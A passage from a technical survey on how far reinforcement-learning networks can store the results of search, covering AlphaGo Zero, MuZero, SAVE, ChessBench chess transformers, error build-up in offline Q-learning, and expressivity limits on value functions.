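| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network was only 89 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. So one pass through the network had replaced nearly all the search that a champion-beating program needed two years earlier. The raw network was still 2,130 points weaker than the same network with search, which, taken literally, means it would win about one game in 200,000.

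A better network also makes the search better, so the training target improves as the network learns, and the rating gap does not measure what share of the search the weights absorbed. Some Go knowledge may also be hard to store in the weights. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, perhaps because a ladder is easier to follow move by move than to recognize in a single pass of the network. The ratings also don't show how the raw network picks its moves. Experiments on Leela Chess Zero, a similar network for chess, have found signs of look-ahead inside a single pass.

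Search during play helped a trained MuZero less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Atari, extra simulations improved play only slightly, and not at all beyond about 100 per move. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to using the raw network. They concluded that the raw policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search." In Go, MuZero continued to benefit from searches of up to ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than those it had trained on.

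### An exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search at play time a given amount of extra training can replace. The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. To compare training with search, Jones had snapshots from the 9×9 board play with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions.

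Using ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, at the same playing strength. This held until the search tree was down to a single position. For example, if a player needed to search 300 positions per move, a network of the same size given ten times the training would need to search about 20 to play equally well.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation at play time to improve play much more than the same amount of computation in training, because a search has to find a good move for one position, while training has to improve the network over the whole range of positions.

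The exchange rate also gives a break-even rule. If $C$ is the computation spent on training and $t$ the computation per move needed to reach a fixed strength, then

$$t \propto C^{-\log_{10} 15} \approx C^{-1.18}$$

Over $n$ moves the total compute is $C + nt$, and setting its derivative to zero gives a minimum at $C \approx 1.18\,nt$. Reaching a given strength with the least compute therefore means using slightly more on training than on all the moves the program will ever make. The more games a program will play, the longer it should train and the less it should search on each move.

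The rule applies only within the range Jones measured, and 9×9 Hex is a small game. Jones's best agents matched a program that plays it perfectly, and search cannot improve on perfect play. In full-size Go, the raw network was far from perfect. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found strength growing with training computation in much the same way in Connect Four and Pentago, so that part of the pattern is not unique to Hex. Jones's training computation also included a great deal of search, since the networks learned from games in which every move was chosen using a 64-position search tree.

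### SAVE: keeping the values as well

Visit counts can be a poor record of what a search has found. Suppose that 95 of the 100 actions in some state are fatal and the search has time for ten simulations. If each one tries a different action at random, the search will miss all five safe actions about 58% of the time. When that happens, the search has found that ten actions are fatal, but a network trained on its visit counts will be trained to prefer those ten.

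Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, avoid this by training on the search's values. Their method, SAVE, begins each search with the network's own estimate $Q_w(s,a)$ and treats it as the result of one earlier visit. After the search has recorded returns $R_i$ for an action, its estimate is

$$Q_{\text{search}}(s,a) = \frac{Q_w(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} R_i(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

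Training combines the ordinary Q-learning loss on real experience with an amortization loss. The amortization loss converts the network's and the search's action values into probabilities and moves the network's probabilities toward the search's. If an action looked good at first but turned out badly in the search, training lowers the network's value for it, even though the agent never took it.

Hamrick and colleagues' 100-action problem, called Tightrope, is a chain of eleven states. With 95% of the actions fatal and ten simulations per move, an agent trained on visit counts, as AlphaZero is, did worse than Q-learning without search. SAVE did well with ten simulations and even with five. The agent trained on visit counts caught up at about fifty simulations and above, so the weakness applies to small searches and not to AlphaZero's searches of 800 or more simulations.

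SAVE came close to the maximum score on block-stacking tasks in a physics simulator, which had up to tens of thousands of possible actions per step. It used ten simulations per step in training. A pure search with 1,000 simulations per step did poorly, even though it had a trained value function to score the leaves of its search tree.

A variant of SAVE without the amortization loss best shows whether search results need to be stored in the network. It searched just as much during training but learned only from the actions it took. When Hamrick and colleagues turned off its search at test time, its performance collapsed. SAVE itself needed search at test time much less, and they attribute most of its gains to search during training. The agent therefore had to train its network on the search results as well as search during training. It also needed the Q-learning loss to keep the stored values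 accurate, because ten simulations give noisy estimates. Without that loss, performance fell sharply.

A Q-learning agent given as many real transitions as SAVE got from real experience and search combined still scored lower, so the extra data from simulated steps does not explain SAVE's advantage. On 14 Atari games, with three training runs per game, SAVE improved on R2D2, a strong Q-learning agent, by a median of 40%. In all of these experiments SAVE searched with a perfect model, which an agent outside a simulator would rarely have.

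### Separating training from test time

MuZero's search does three jobs. It supplies the targets for learning, it chooses the moves in training and so determines which states the agent sees, and it chooses the moves at test time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these on and off separately in eight tasks. They set the score of an untrained network to 0 and the score of the full MuZero to 100. An agent that looked only one step ahead for its targets, and otherwise didn't search, had a median score of 46.7. The agents in the table below used deeper search in training, but all of them played the test with the raw network:

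| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
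| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Agents that used search throughout training but not at test time kept a median of 90% of the full system's score. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. In Go, the network without search won 40% of its games against a strong amateur-level program, while the full MuZero won 72%. Even in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, the network without search solved 85% of the puzzles, compared with 97% for the full system.

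Search contributes to training partly by giving the agent better experience, which complicates the idea that training simply stores the results of planning. In the middle column's runs, the network learned from one-step targets rather than from the deep search's recommendations. It still benefited from the search, which led the agent into more useful states. This worked better than anything else in Hero and Minipacman.

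Deep search was often unnecessary even for computing the targets. Trees two steps deep produced reasonable raw networks in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees produced better ones. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the network worse. The success of shallow trees fits Sutton's point that many shallow searches can add up to a deep one.

More search at test time did not reliably help either. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the model with the real simulator raised scores by a median of only about two points. The researchers speculate that the extra computation would help more if it were used for further training on the data the agent already had.

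Replacing MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the move probabilities and tries every action, lowered scores drastically, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest stored value was much worse than following the raw policy. This is probably because the values are accurate only for the kinds of moves the policy tends to make. An agent that searches more widely will reach states whose values are badly wrong, and it will favor those whose values are too high. Even though programmers wrote the search procedure, its performance is limited by the accuracy of the learned values it maximizes.

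Search was similarly limited in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents' scores leveled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Search had a clearer advantage in Alver and Precup's tests, perhaps because the method it was compared with, unlike MuZero's raw policy, had not already learned from the same search.

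## ChessBench: a chess network trained on a search engine's evaluations

AlphaZero's network learns from a search that it also guides, so its training both produces good evaluations and stores them in the network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) studied only the storage in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches deeply before every move, to evaluate billions of moves, and trained a network to predict the evaluations. The network played no games during training and never learned from its own estimates. The experiment can therefore show how much of Stockfish's skill at evaluation a network can store, but not whether bootstrapping would have produced that skill without Stockfish.

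### The labels and the network

Ruoss and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google, downloaded 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Without duplicates, these contained about 530 million positions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and scored the move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns a score of $c$ centipawns into a chance of winning:

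$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn converts to 59%, and any forced checkmate counts as 100%. The dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these action values. A single copy of Stockfish would take about 24 years (8,864 days) to compute them.

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. Its input is a position, written as a string of 77 characters, and a move. The network gives a probability to each of 128 equal bins that cover the scale from 0% to 100%. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains Stockfish's value and, to a lesser extent, of the bins beside it.

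To choose a move in position $s$, the program runs the network once for each legal move $a$, which usually means about 30 times. It then averages over the bins,

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} z_i\,P(z_i \mid s, a)$$

where $z_i$ is the win percentage that bin $i$ stands for, and plays the move with the highest average. If the network put 60% of its probability near 70 and 40% near 50, the move's value would be 62%. This is the same lookup as in the maze, with a network in place of the table. The program compares stored action values and never generates the positions that would follow.

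### Results against engines that search

The largest network, with 270 million weights, solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move of the solution was right. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design:

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
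|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
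| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the source of the labels) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer finished 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data, so it should score about 9% of the points in a match between them. The transformer was level with Leela's policy network, which needs only one pass per position. The value-network players look one move ahead by evaluating the position after each legal move. This lookahead makes Leela 126 Elo points stronger than it is when following its policy network, and AlphaZero 215 points stronger.

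A search of 400 simulations adds 566 rating points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. Larger searches add more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network, trained with limited computing power, that was rated 1,658 playing from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The returns diminished, with the last tenfold increase in search adding only 137 points.

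AlphaZero with search solved almost the same share of puzzles as the largest transformer, but its rating was 171 points higher, so much of the difference in playing strength does not show up in puzzle scores.

In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, the largest transformer took 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while the Stockfish setting used to produce the labels took 1,525. At those speeds, the network would have to play roughly 520 million moves to make up for the engine time spent on labels alone, and it would play them less well than Stockfish. The network isn't especially fast either, since Leela's 400-simulation search took only 116 milliseconds.

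### Grandmaster strength

In blitz games, which last a few minutes, the largest transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2895 when it accepted only human opponents. The paper calls this grandmaster level. When the transformer played mostly other programs, its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues used this lower rating to set their tournament's scale, so the transformer's tournament rating is also 2299.

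Ruoss and colleagues offer possible reasons for the difference of almost 600 points. Humans and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Strong players who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to bots came from a single blunder.

The third reason is that humans tend to resign lost games, while bots play on, and the network has trouble finishing games it is winning. Every forced mate has the same label, so the network might start on a mate in three, switch to a different mate in five, and keep switching until the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever both gave all five more than a 99% chance of winning. They also had the program treat a move as a draw if it would repeat a position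 for the third time, because the network's input is only the current board. So the rated player used some search, but only in games it had practically won.

*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, an online post, objected that people who seek out a bot to play on Lichess may not be typical players. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, and the post's author withdrew the objection. The evidence still comes only from fast games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" because nobody has tested a chess network of this kind at classical time controls, where human players have hours to calculate.

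### Memorization

Remembering training positions can explain little of the network's 95.4% score on the puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so remembering all of them would account for 1.33 percentage points of that score. The overlap was larger for positions in the test games, at 14.7%, but most of those came from the first few moves. The network also has far too few weights to work as a lookup table, with about 57 training values for each weight.

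When Ruoss and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million weights or more did memorize. They kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. This overfitting did not occur with larger training sets or in any of the three main networks.

The networks generalize more easily to new positions from ordinary games than to unusual positions. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the smallest transformer's rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own 270-million-weight network to predict Stockfish's best move in ChessBench positions, after removing every position that can arise only when a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network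 still made legal moves 99.6% of the time and solved 54.7% of the puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

The network did worse with more extreme changes. On boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. In tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, it placed between levels 2 and 3 in normal chess and between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. Stockfish evaluates each new position by searching, while the network relies on what carries over from training. Against the mix of humans and bots on Lichess, who may also depend on familiar openings, the network's rating was about the same in normal chess and Chess960.

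### What the ablations found

Going from 9 to 136 million weights added 234 points in the tournament, and doubling the size from there added another 40. The second gain is uncertain because *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a different chess network, rates the largest of the three ChessBench networks below the middle one. Its ratings, based on games against a weakened Stockfish, are 2403 for the smallest, 2584 for the middle one and 2505 for the largest.

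Ruoss and colleagues ran most of their other comparisons on the smallest network, with a tenth of the games. The network trained to predict the value of each move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, compared with 77.5% for the one trained on the value of each position and 65.7% for the one trained on only the best move. But the first network had about 30 times as many examples, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves. When all three trained on 40 million examples, the two value networks were equally strong, and both were about 250 points above the network that learned only the best move.

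The likely reason is that a best-move label leaves out Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a network trained on probabilities for all the moves would perform almost as well. AlphaZero's visit counts are one such target.

A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, so a network with more layers can do longer step-by-step calculations, possibly including search. Networks with the same total number of weights solved 54.7% of the puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A network evidently needs several steps to evaluate a position well, but we can't tell from these results what the steps are.

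### The remaining gap

Better labels would probably not have helped much, at least for a small network. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long to label each move, the smallest network's puzzle score stayed between 83% and 85%. They leave open whether larger networks would close the gap or a different design is needed.

Network design does affect playing strength. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4, the project's strongest transformer, plays nearly 300 Elo points better from its policy alone than the project's best convolutional network, which has more weights. Every transformer layer can connect any two squares, whereas a convolutional layer passes information only between neighboring squares, so information about a piece in one corner needs at least seven layers to reach the opposite corner.

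*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a transformer one input for each square and a component that adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position on the board. In small networks, this component added 83 points over a standard way of encoding the squares. Monroe and colleagues think a position encoding that weakens the connection between distant squares held back DeepMind's network. That may be wrong, because Ruoss and colleagues say they used learned encodings, which have no such built-in weakening.

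Some of the gap seems to come from problems that take many moves to work out. Miłosz and colleagues gave BT4 positions with a forced mate and let it play without search:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer mates also give the network more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only part of the decline. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, and the network solves 77.2% of mates in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network must find the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a mate in one.

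Networks also sometimes find a solution but fail to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied T82, the Leela network from the ChessBench tournament. (T82 is a transformer, though Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional.) In many puzzles, one of the middle layers ranked the winning move first, but the last layers replaced it with a safer one. Bad labels did not cause this, because the search results used as training targets would have put almost all their weight on the winning move.

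### Chess without search since 2024

Leela's developers responded to DeepMind's paper within weeks. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that the project's newest networks, also running without search, solved more of the hardest puzzles than DeepMind's largest network.

Monroe and colleagues later measured playing strength on the ChessBench scale, with DeepMind's largest network fixed at 2299. Their 191-million-weight network reached 2374 when it played its policy's top choice, and 2466 when it compared the values of the positions after each legal move. The policy player needs one pass through the network per move and uses about 1/56 as much computation as DeepMind's network. In the same puzzle test, the policy player solved 93.5% of the puzzles, DeepMind's network solved 94.2%, and the value player solved 97.2%.

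This network, too, stores the results of search, because it learned from games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. Search is still useful, since putting the network into the full Leela engine raised the engine's strength by more than 100 points. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks have won several major computer tournaments, one of them by beating Stockfish in the final.

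Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the same kind of network by bootstrapping alone. They started from BT4's trained weights and let it play against itself without any tree search. If $v(s)$ is the network's estimate of the expected score for the player to move, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, then each move from $s$ to $s'$ was judged by

$$A = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

The first term is the new estimate from the mover's point of view, since the opponent moves next. Training made moves with a positive $A$ more likely and shifted $v(s)$ toward $1 - v(s')$, which is a one-step backup.

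After 2,000 training steps, the best version was about 17 points stronger than the original, though some of that gain may be luck because it was the best of many settings. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In nearly all the newly solved positions, the original network had ranked the right move second or third. In 390 of the positions it got wrong, the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%, and training fixed none of these. Self-play can only reinforce moves that the network tries, and it seldom tries moves with such a low probability.

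For comparison, they trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions. It then solved 96.8% of new puzzles but lost 258 rating points, which is another reason not to treat puzzle scores as a measure of playing strength. The small gain from self-play is weak evidence about bootstrapping in general, because the run was short and started from weights that already reflected a great deal of search.

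## Long tasks and complex value functions: two limits on storing a plan

Stockfish gave the ChessBench network a finished evaluation of every move, so the network's own mistakes never entered its training targets. An agent without such a teacher has to compute values by backups from its own estimates, and errors in those estimates can accumulate over a long task. The second limit is that the correct values may be too irregular for any network of reasonable size to store, even if the agent makes no errors and the rules of the task are short.

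### Joining recorded trips

Backups do their most search-like work in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trips, called trajectories, and can't try anything for itself. Suppose a task has three states, A, B and C, and the data contain three trips:

1. From A, go to B, then turn left. The trip ends with a reward of 0.
2. From C, go to B, then turn right. The trip ends with a reward of 1.
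3. From A, stop immediately. The trip ends with a reward of 0.5.

No trip in the data goes from A to B and then right. But a backup at B assigns a value of 1 to turning right and 0 to turning left. With a discount of 0.9, a backup at A then assigns a value of 0.9 × max(0, 1) = 0.9 to going to B. This is higher than the value of stopping, so the agent will go to B and turn right, following the first half of one trip and the second half of another.

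Taking the maximum makes this a search. An agent that copied the more successful of the two trips from A would stop and collect 0.5. An agent whose backups averaged over the recorded turns at B would do the same, because it would value B at 0.5 and going there at only 0.45.

The savings grow quickly with more data. Suppose ten recorded trips share a start, an end and five crossing points in between, but take different routes from each point to the next. Each of the six stretches then has ten versions, which makes a million possible routes, and the data contain ten of them. Backups find the best of the million by comparing ten options at the start and at each of the five crossing points.

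The same maximum can also select a mistaken value. Suppose B has a third action that never appears in the data. A table would have no entry for it, but a network outputs a number for any action. If that number happens to be 2, the next backup assigns a value of 1.8 to going from A to B, and an offline agent never gets the experience that would correct it. Offline methods therefore usually keep the agent close to the actions in the data.

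### How errors build up

Errors also spread when the data cover every action. Take a long corridor where the last move earns a reward of 1, with a discount of 0.99, and suppose the network always ends up 0.01 above the target it is trained on. One move from the goal, its value is 1.01 instead of 1. Two moves away, the target is 0.99 × 1.01, which already includes the first error, and the network adds another 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ is the error added each time, the total error $k$ moves from the goal is

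$$e_k = \varepsilon + \gamma e_{k-1} = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

A hundred moves from the goal, the correct value is 0.37 and the error is 0.63. If every state had the same error, the agent would still choose the right moves, but real errors vary from state to state. At that distance, a square one move closer to the goal is worth only about 0.004 more, so small variations in the error are enough to hide the difference.

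Each backup takes a maximum, so it tends to overestimate even when the individual estimates are too high as often as they are too low. If two actions are equally good and each estimate is independently 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low with equal probability, the larger estimate is too high three times out of four, and the backup overestimates by 0.005 on average.

A table avoids the problem because each sweep shrinks the old errors by the discount factor and adds no new ones. A network that can't match all its targets exactly adds a little error at every step in the chain.

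One remedy is to use fewer links. With ten-step targets, which add up ten recorded rewards before using an estimate, the error at a hundred moves drops from 0.63 to 0.07. Searching ten moves ahead when choosing an action helps much less, reducing the error only to 0.54 even with a perfect model, because the values at the end of the search contain the errors from the other ninety moves.

But longer targets do less of this joining, because within each target the agent evaluates the recorded actions instead of the best possible ones. In the three-state example, a two-step target for going from A to B follows the recorded left turn and equals 0, so the agent stops at A.

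### A test with a billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether this build-up happens in practice on a task called a combination lock. The lock is a row of up to 4,096 states. Each state has two actions, one that moves the agent forward and one that sends it back to the start, and the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end. They trained DQN with ordinary one-step targets and with 64-step targets, on data that covered the whole lock. Both versions had the same correct values to learn, but in the longest lock the one-step version had to chain about 4,000 estimates together, while the 64-step version had to chain about 64.

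The two versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the correct ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Small errors matter most at the start, where the wrong action wastes only one step, so the correct values of the two actions differ by only 1 (−4,095 and −4,096 in the longest lock). Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-changing targets helped little or not at all.

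The main experiments used four simulated robot tasks, which are among the hardest in the public collection OGBench. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes. In two others, an arm presses buttons to solve the puzzle Lights Out on a 4×5 or 4×6 board. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agent has to reach whatever goal it is given at test time. Its training data came from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or wandered the maze at random, so the agent had to work out how to reach the goal by combining pieces of this random behavior.

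Park and colleagues trained on datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. A million is typical for this field. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images and dropping goals too unlike the data.

None of the four standard methods tested, three from reinforcement learning and one that only imitates the data, solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. All of them failed completely on the eight cubes, and performance often leveled off far below 100%. Making one method's network 35 times larger, with 591 million weights, helped on some tasks, but the method still did not master them. The data were probably good enough, because the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts.

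Shortening the chain helped more than any other change. One comparison only replaced one-step targets with $n$-step targets, keeping the network and training objective the same. This substantially improved both final performance on many of the tasks and the gains from extra data.

Error build-up was only part of the problem, because the method that imitates the data also failed on the eight cubes, and it uses no value estimates. It began to succeed there when Park and colleagues split it into two networks, one that picks an intermediate goal and one that picks actions to reach it. The right action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole task, so it is hard to learn directly even when the value estimates are accurate.

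SHARSA, the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, shortens both the chain of estimates and the distance to the next goal. It proposes several intermediate goals, compares their stored values and pursues the best one. Its backups average over the recorded behavior instead of taking a maximum, so it does less joining than Q-learning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this works if short stretches of the data are already close to optimal. They also note that SHARSA didn't master all four tasks and that more data sometimes made it worse.

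In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park, the paper's first author, estimated that current Q-learning does not scale well to problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Longer targets and intermediate goals reduce the errors only by a constant factor. In the corridor, for instance, ten-step targets reduce the number of links by a factor of ten, but a task ten times as long then has as many links as the original task had with one-step targets. Park also pointed out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, such as AlphaZero, do not use one-step backups.

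Park suggested looking for methods that split a task into goals at many levels, or that learn a model and then practice inside it with fresh experience. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a 2026 reply, agrees that errors compound along the chain of estimates.

The experiments show that a network can closely match its own targets and still store a poor plan, so the agent's training error is a bad guide to whether the search has succeeded. They can't show that one-step backups must fail on long tasks because, as Park and colleagues say, different settings or a much larger network might still work.

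### Simple rules, complicated values

Even an agent whose backups make no errors has to fit the results into its network. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task where this is difficult although the rules fit on two lines. The state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The actions change the state as follows:

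$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1$$

$$f(s,1) = 2s + 2^{-H} \bmod 1$$

Here "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The reward is 1 if $s$ is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, and taking action 1 reduces it by $2(\gamma^{H-1} - \gamma^H)$.

The task is easier to follow in binary. Doubling a number shifts its digits one place to the left, and the state earns a reward whenever its first digit is 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.75$, so $H = 4$, and the starting state is 0.10100. Action 0 leads to 0.0100. Action 1 leads to 0.0101, with an extra 1 in the fourth place. That 1 will reach the first place four moves from now, earning a discounted reward of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Action 1 lowers the immediate reward by only 0.21, so it is better.

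If the fifth digit had already been 1, adding another would have caused a carry and moved that 1 forward by a single place. The reward would come one step sooner, a gain of about 0.11, which is less than the penalty for action 1. So the best policy takes action 1 exactly when digit $H+1$ is 0.

That digit alternates as $s$ increases. With $H = 4$, the best action changes every 1/32, which makes 32 intervals. In general there are $2^{H+1}$ intervals, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a discount of 0.99, while the graph of each action's rule still has at most three straight pieces. The optimal value function is a fractal, with detail at every scale.

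Dong and colleagues considered networks that compute functions made of straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons can produce at most $d+1$ pieces, so it would need about a million neurons to store values that give the exact policy for $H = 20$. Dong and colleagues proved that even an approximate policy made of straight pieces needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$ if it is to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs exponentially many neurons.

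Looking ahead lets the agent store a simpler function. With a search of $k$ steps, $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces are enough for optimal play. For $H = 20$, ten steps of search cut the number of pieces from about two million to 2,048. But the agent must then check all 1,024 sequences of ten actions before each move, so search grows by about the same factor as storage shrinks.

The result depends heavily on the fixed number of layers. Ten layers of 1,023 neurons each can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, so counting pieces doesn't rule out this network even for a discount of 0.99. A very short program can also find the right digit by doubling $s$ repeatedly and reading the digit that comes to the front. A deep network could do the same, one layer at a time, though it would then be calculating the answer at each decision instead of storing it. Dong and colleagues tried networks built to imitate repeated backups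 and found them hard to train even on a toy problem.

To see whether such tasks are rare, they generated 1,000 at random, each with ten steps per episode and rules made of at most four straight pieces. In 8.6% of these tasks, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to make the rules fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of tasks.

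In one task from the second group, the best policy had 765 pieces and the optimal action-value function had about 40,000. DQN did not find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 neurons in its hidden layer and a million episodes of training. Adding a three-step search with a learned model produced near-optimal rewards. Dong and colleagues attribute DQN's failure to the size of the network. But 16,384 neurons are more than enough to represent a policy of 765 pieces, so part of the difficulty may be finding the right weights.

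### Theorems about circuits

A more general measure of a function's complexity is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it. A Boolean circuit combines bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares the complexity of a task's rules with that of its optimal values, using circuits of fixed depth whose size grows only polynomially with the number of input bits.

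Their introductory example has a state of $n$ bits. An action flips any two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all the bits are 0. A single layer of gates can check for the reward, and each new bit depends only on its old value and the action. The agent can reach the reward from 0110 but not from 0111, because flipping two bits at a time can't turn an odd number of 1s into an even one. But to tell whether a state has any value, a circuit must determine whether the number of 1s is even, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can't do this.

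Zhu and colleagues extended this to a broader family of tasks. The agent goes through the bits in a fixed order, decides whether to flip each one, and collects rewards once the bits match a target. The total reward depends on the number of flips needed, which small circuits of fixed depth can't count. They proved that for every target and every order, such circuits can compute the task's rules but not the optimal action values. The result also holds with high probability when flips are allowed only under an additional condition drawn at random from a certain class. The proofs use only established facts about circuits.

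However, Feng and Zhong (2023) point out in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that a single neuron sums its inputs, so a neural network with a few layers can do the counting that these circuits can't. The tasks of Zhu and colleagues therefore don't show a limit on neural networks.

Feng and Zhong replaced the counting with a much harder problem, 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In their task, the agent sees a formula and can give up immediately for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and gets 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it isn't. The rules are simple, but to choose the first action correctly, the agent has to know whether the formula has a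 solution.

They proved that a network with a fixed number of layers, polynomially many neurons and limited numerical precision can represent the rules of this task. They also proved that, if TC⁰ ≠ NP, such a network cannot represent the task's optimal policy or values. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits whose gates include majority votes.

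In a second task, the agent sees a diagram of a circuit and computes its gates one by one, with a reward if the final output is 1. The optimal policy is simple, since the agent only has to pick a gate whose inputs are ready, but the value at the start depends on what the whole circuit will output. Assuming that TC⁰ ≠ P, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, fixed-depth networks of polynomial size can represent the optimal policy but not its values.

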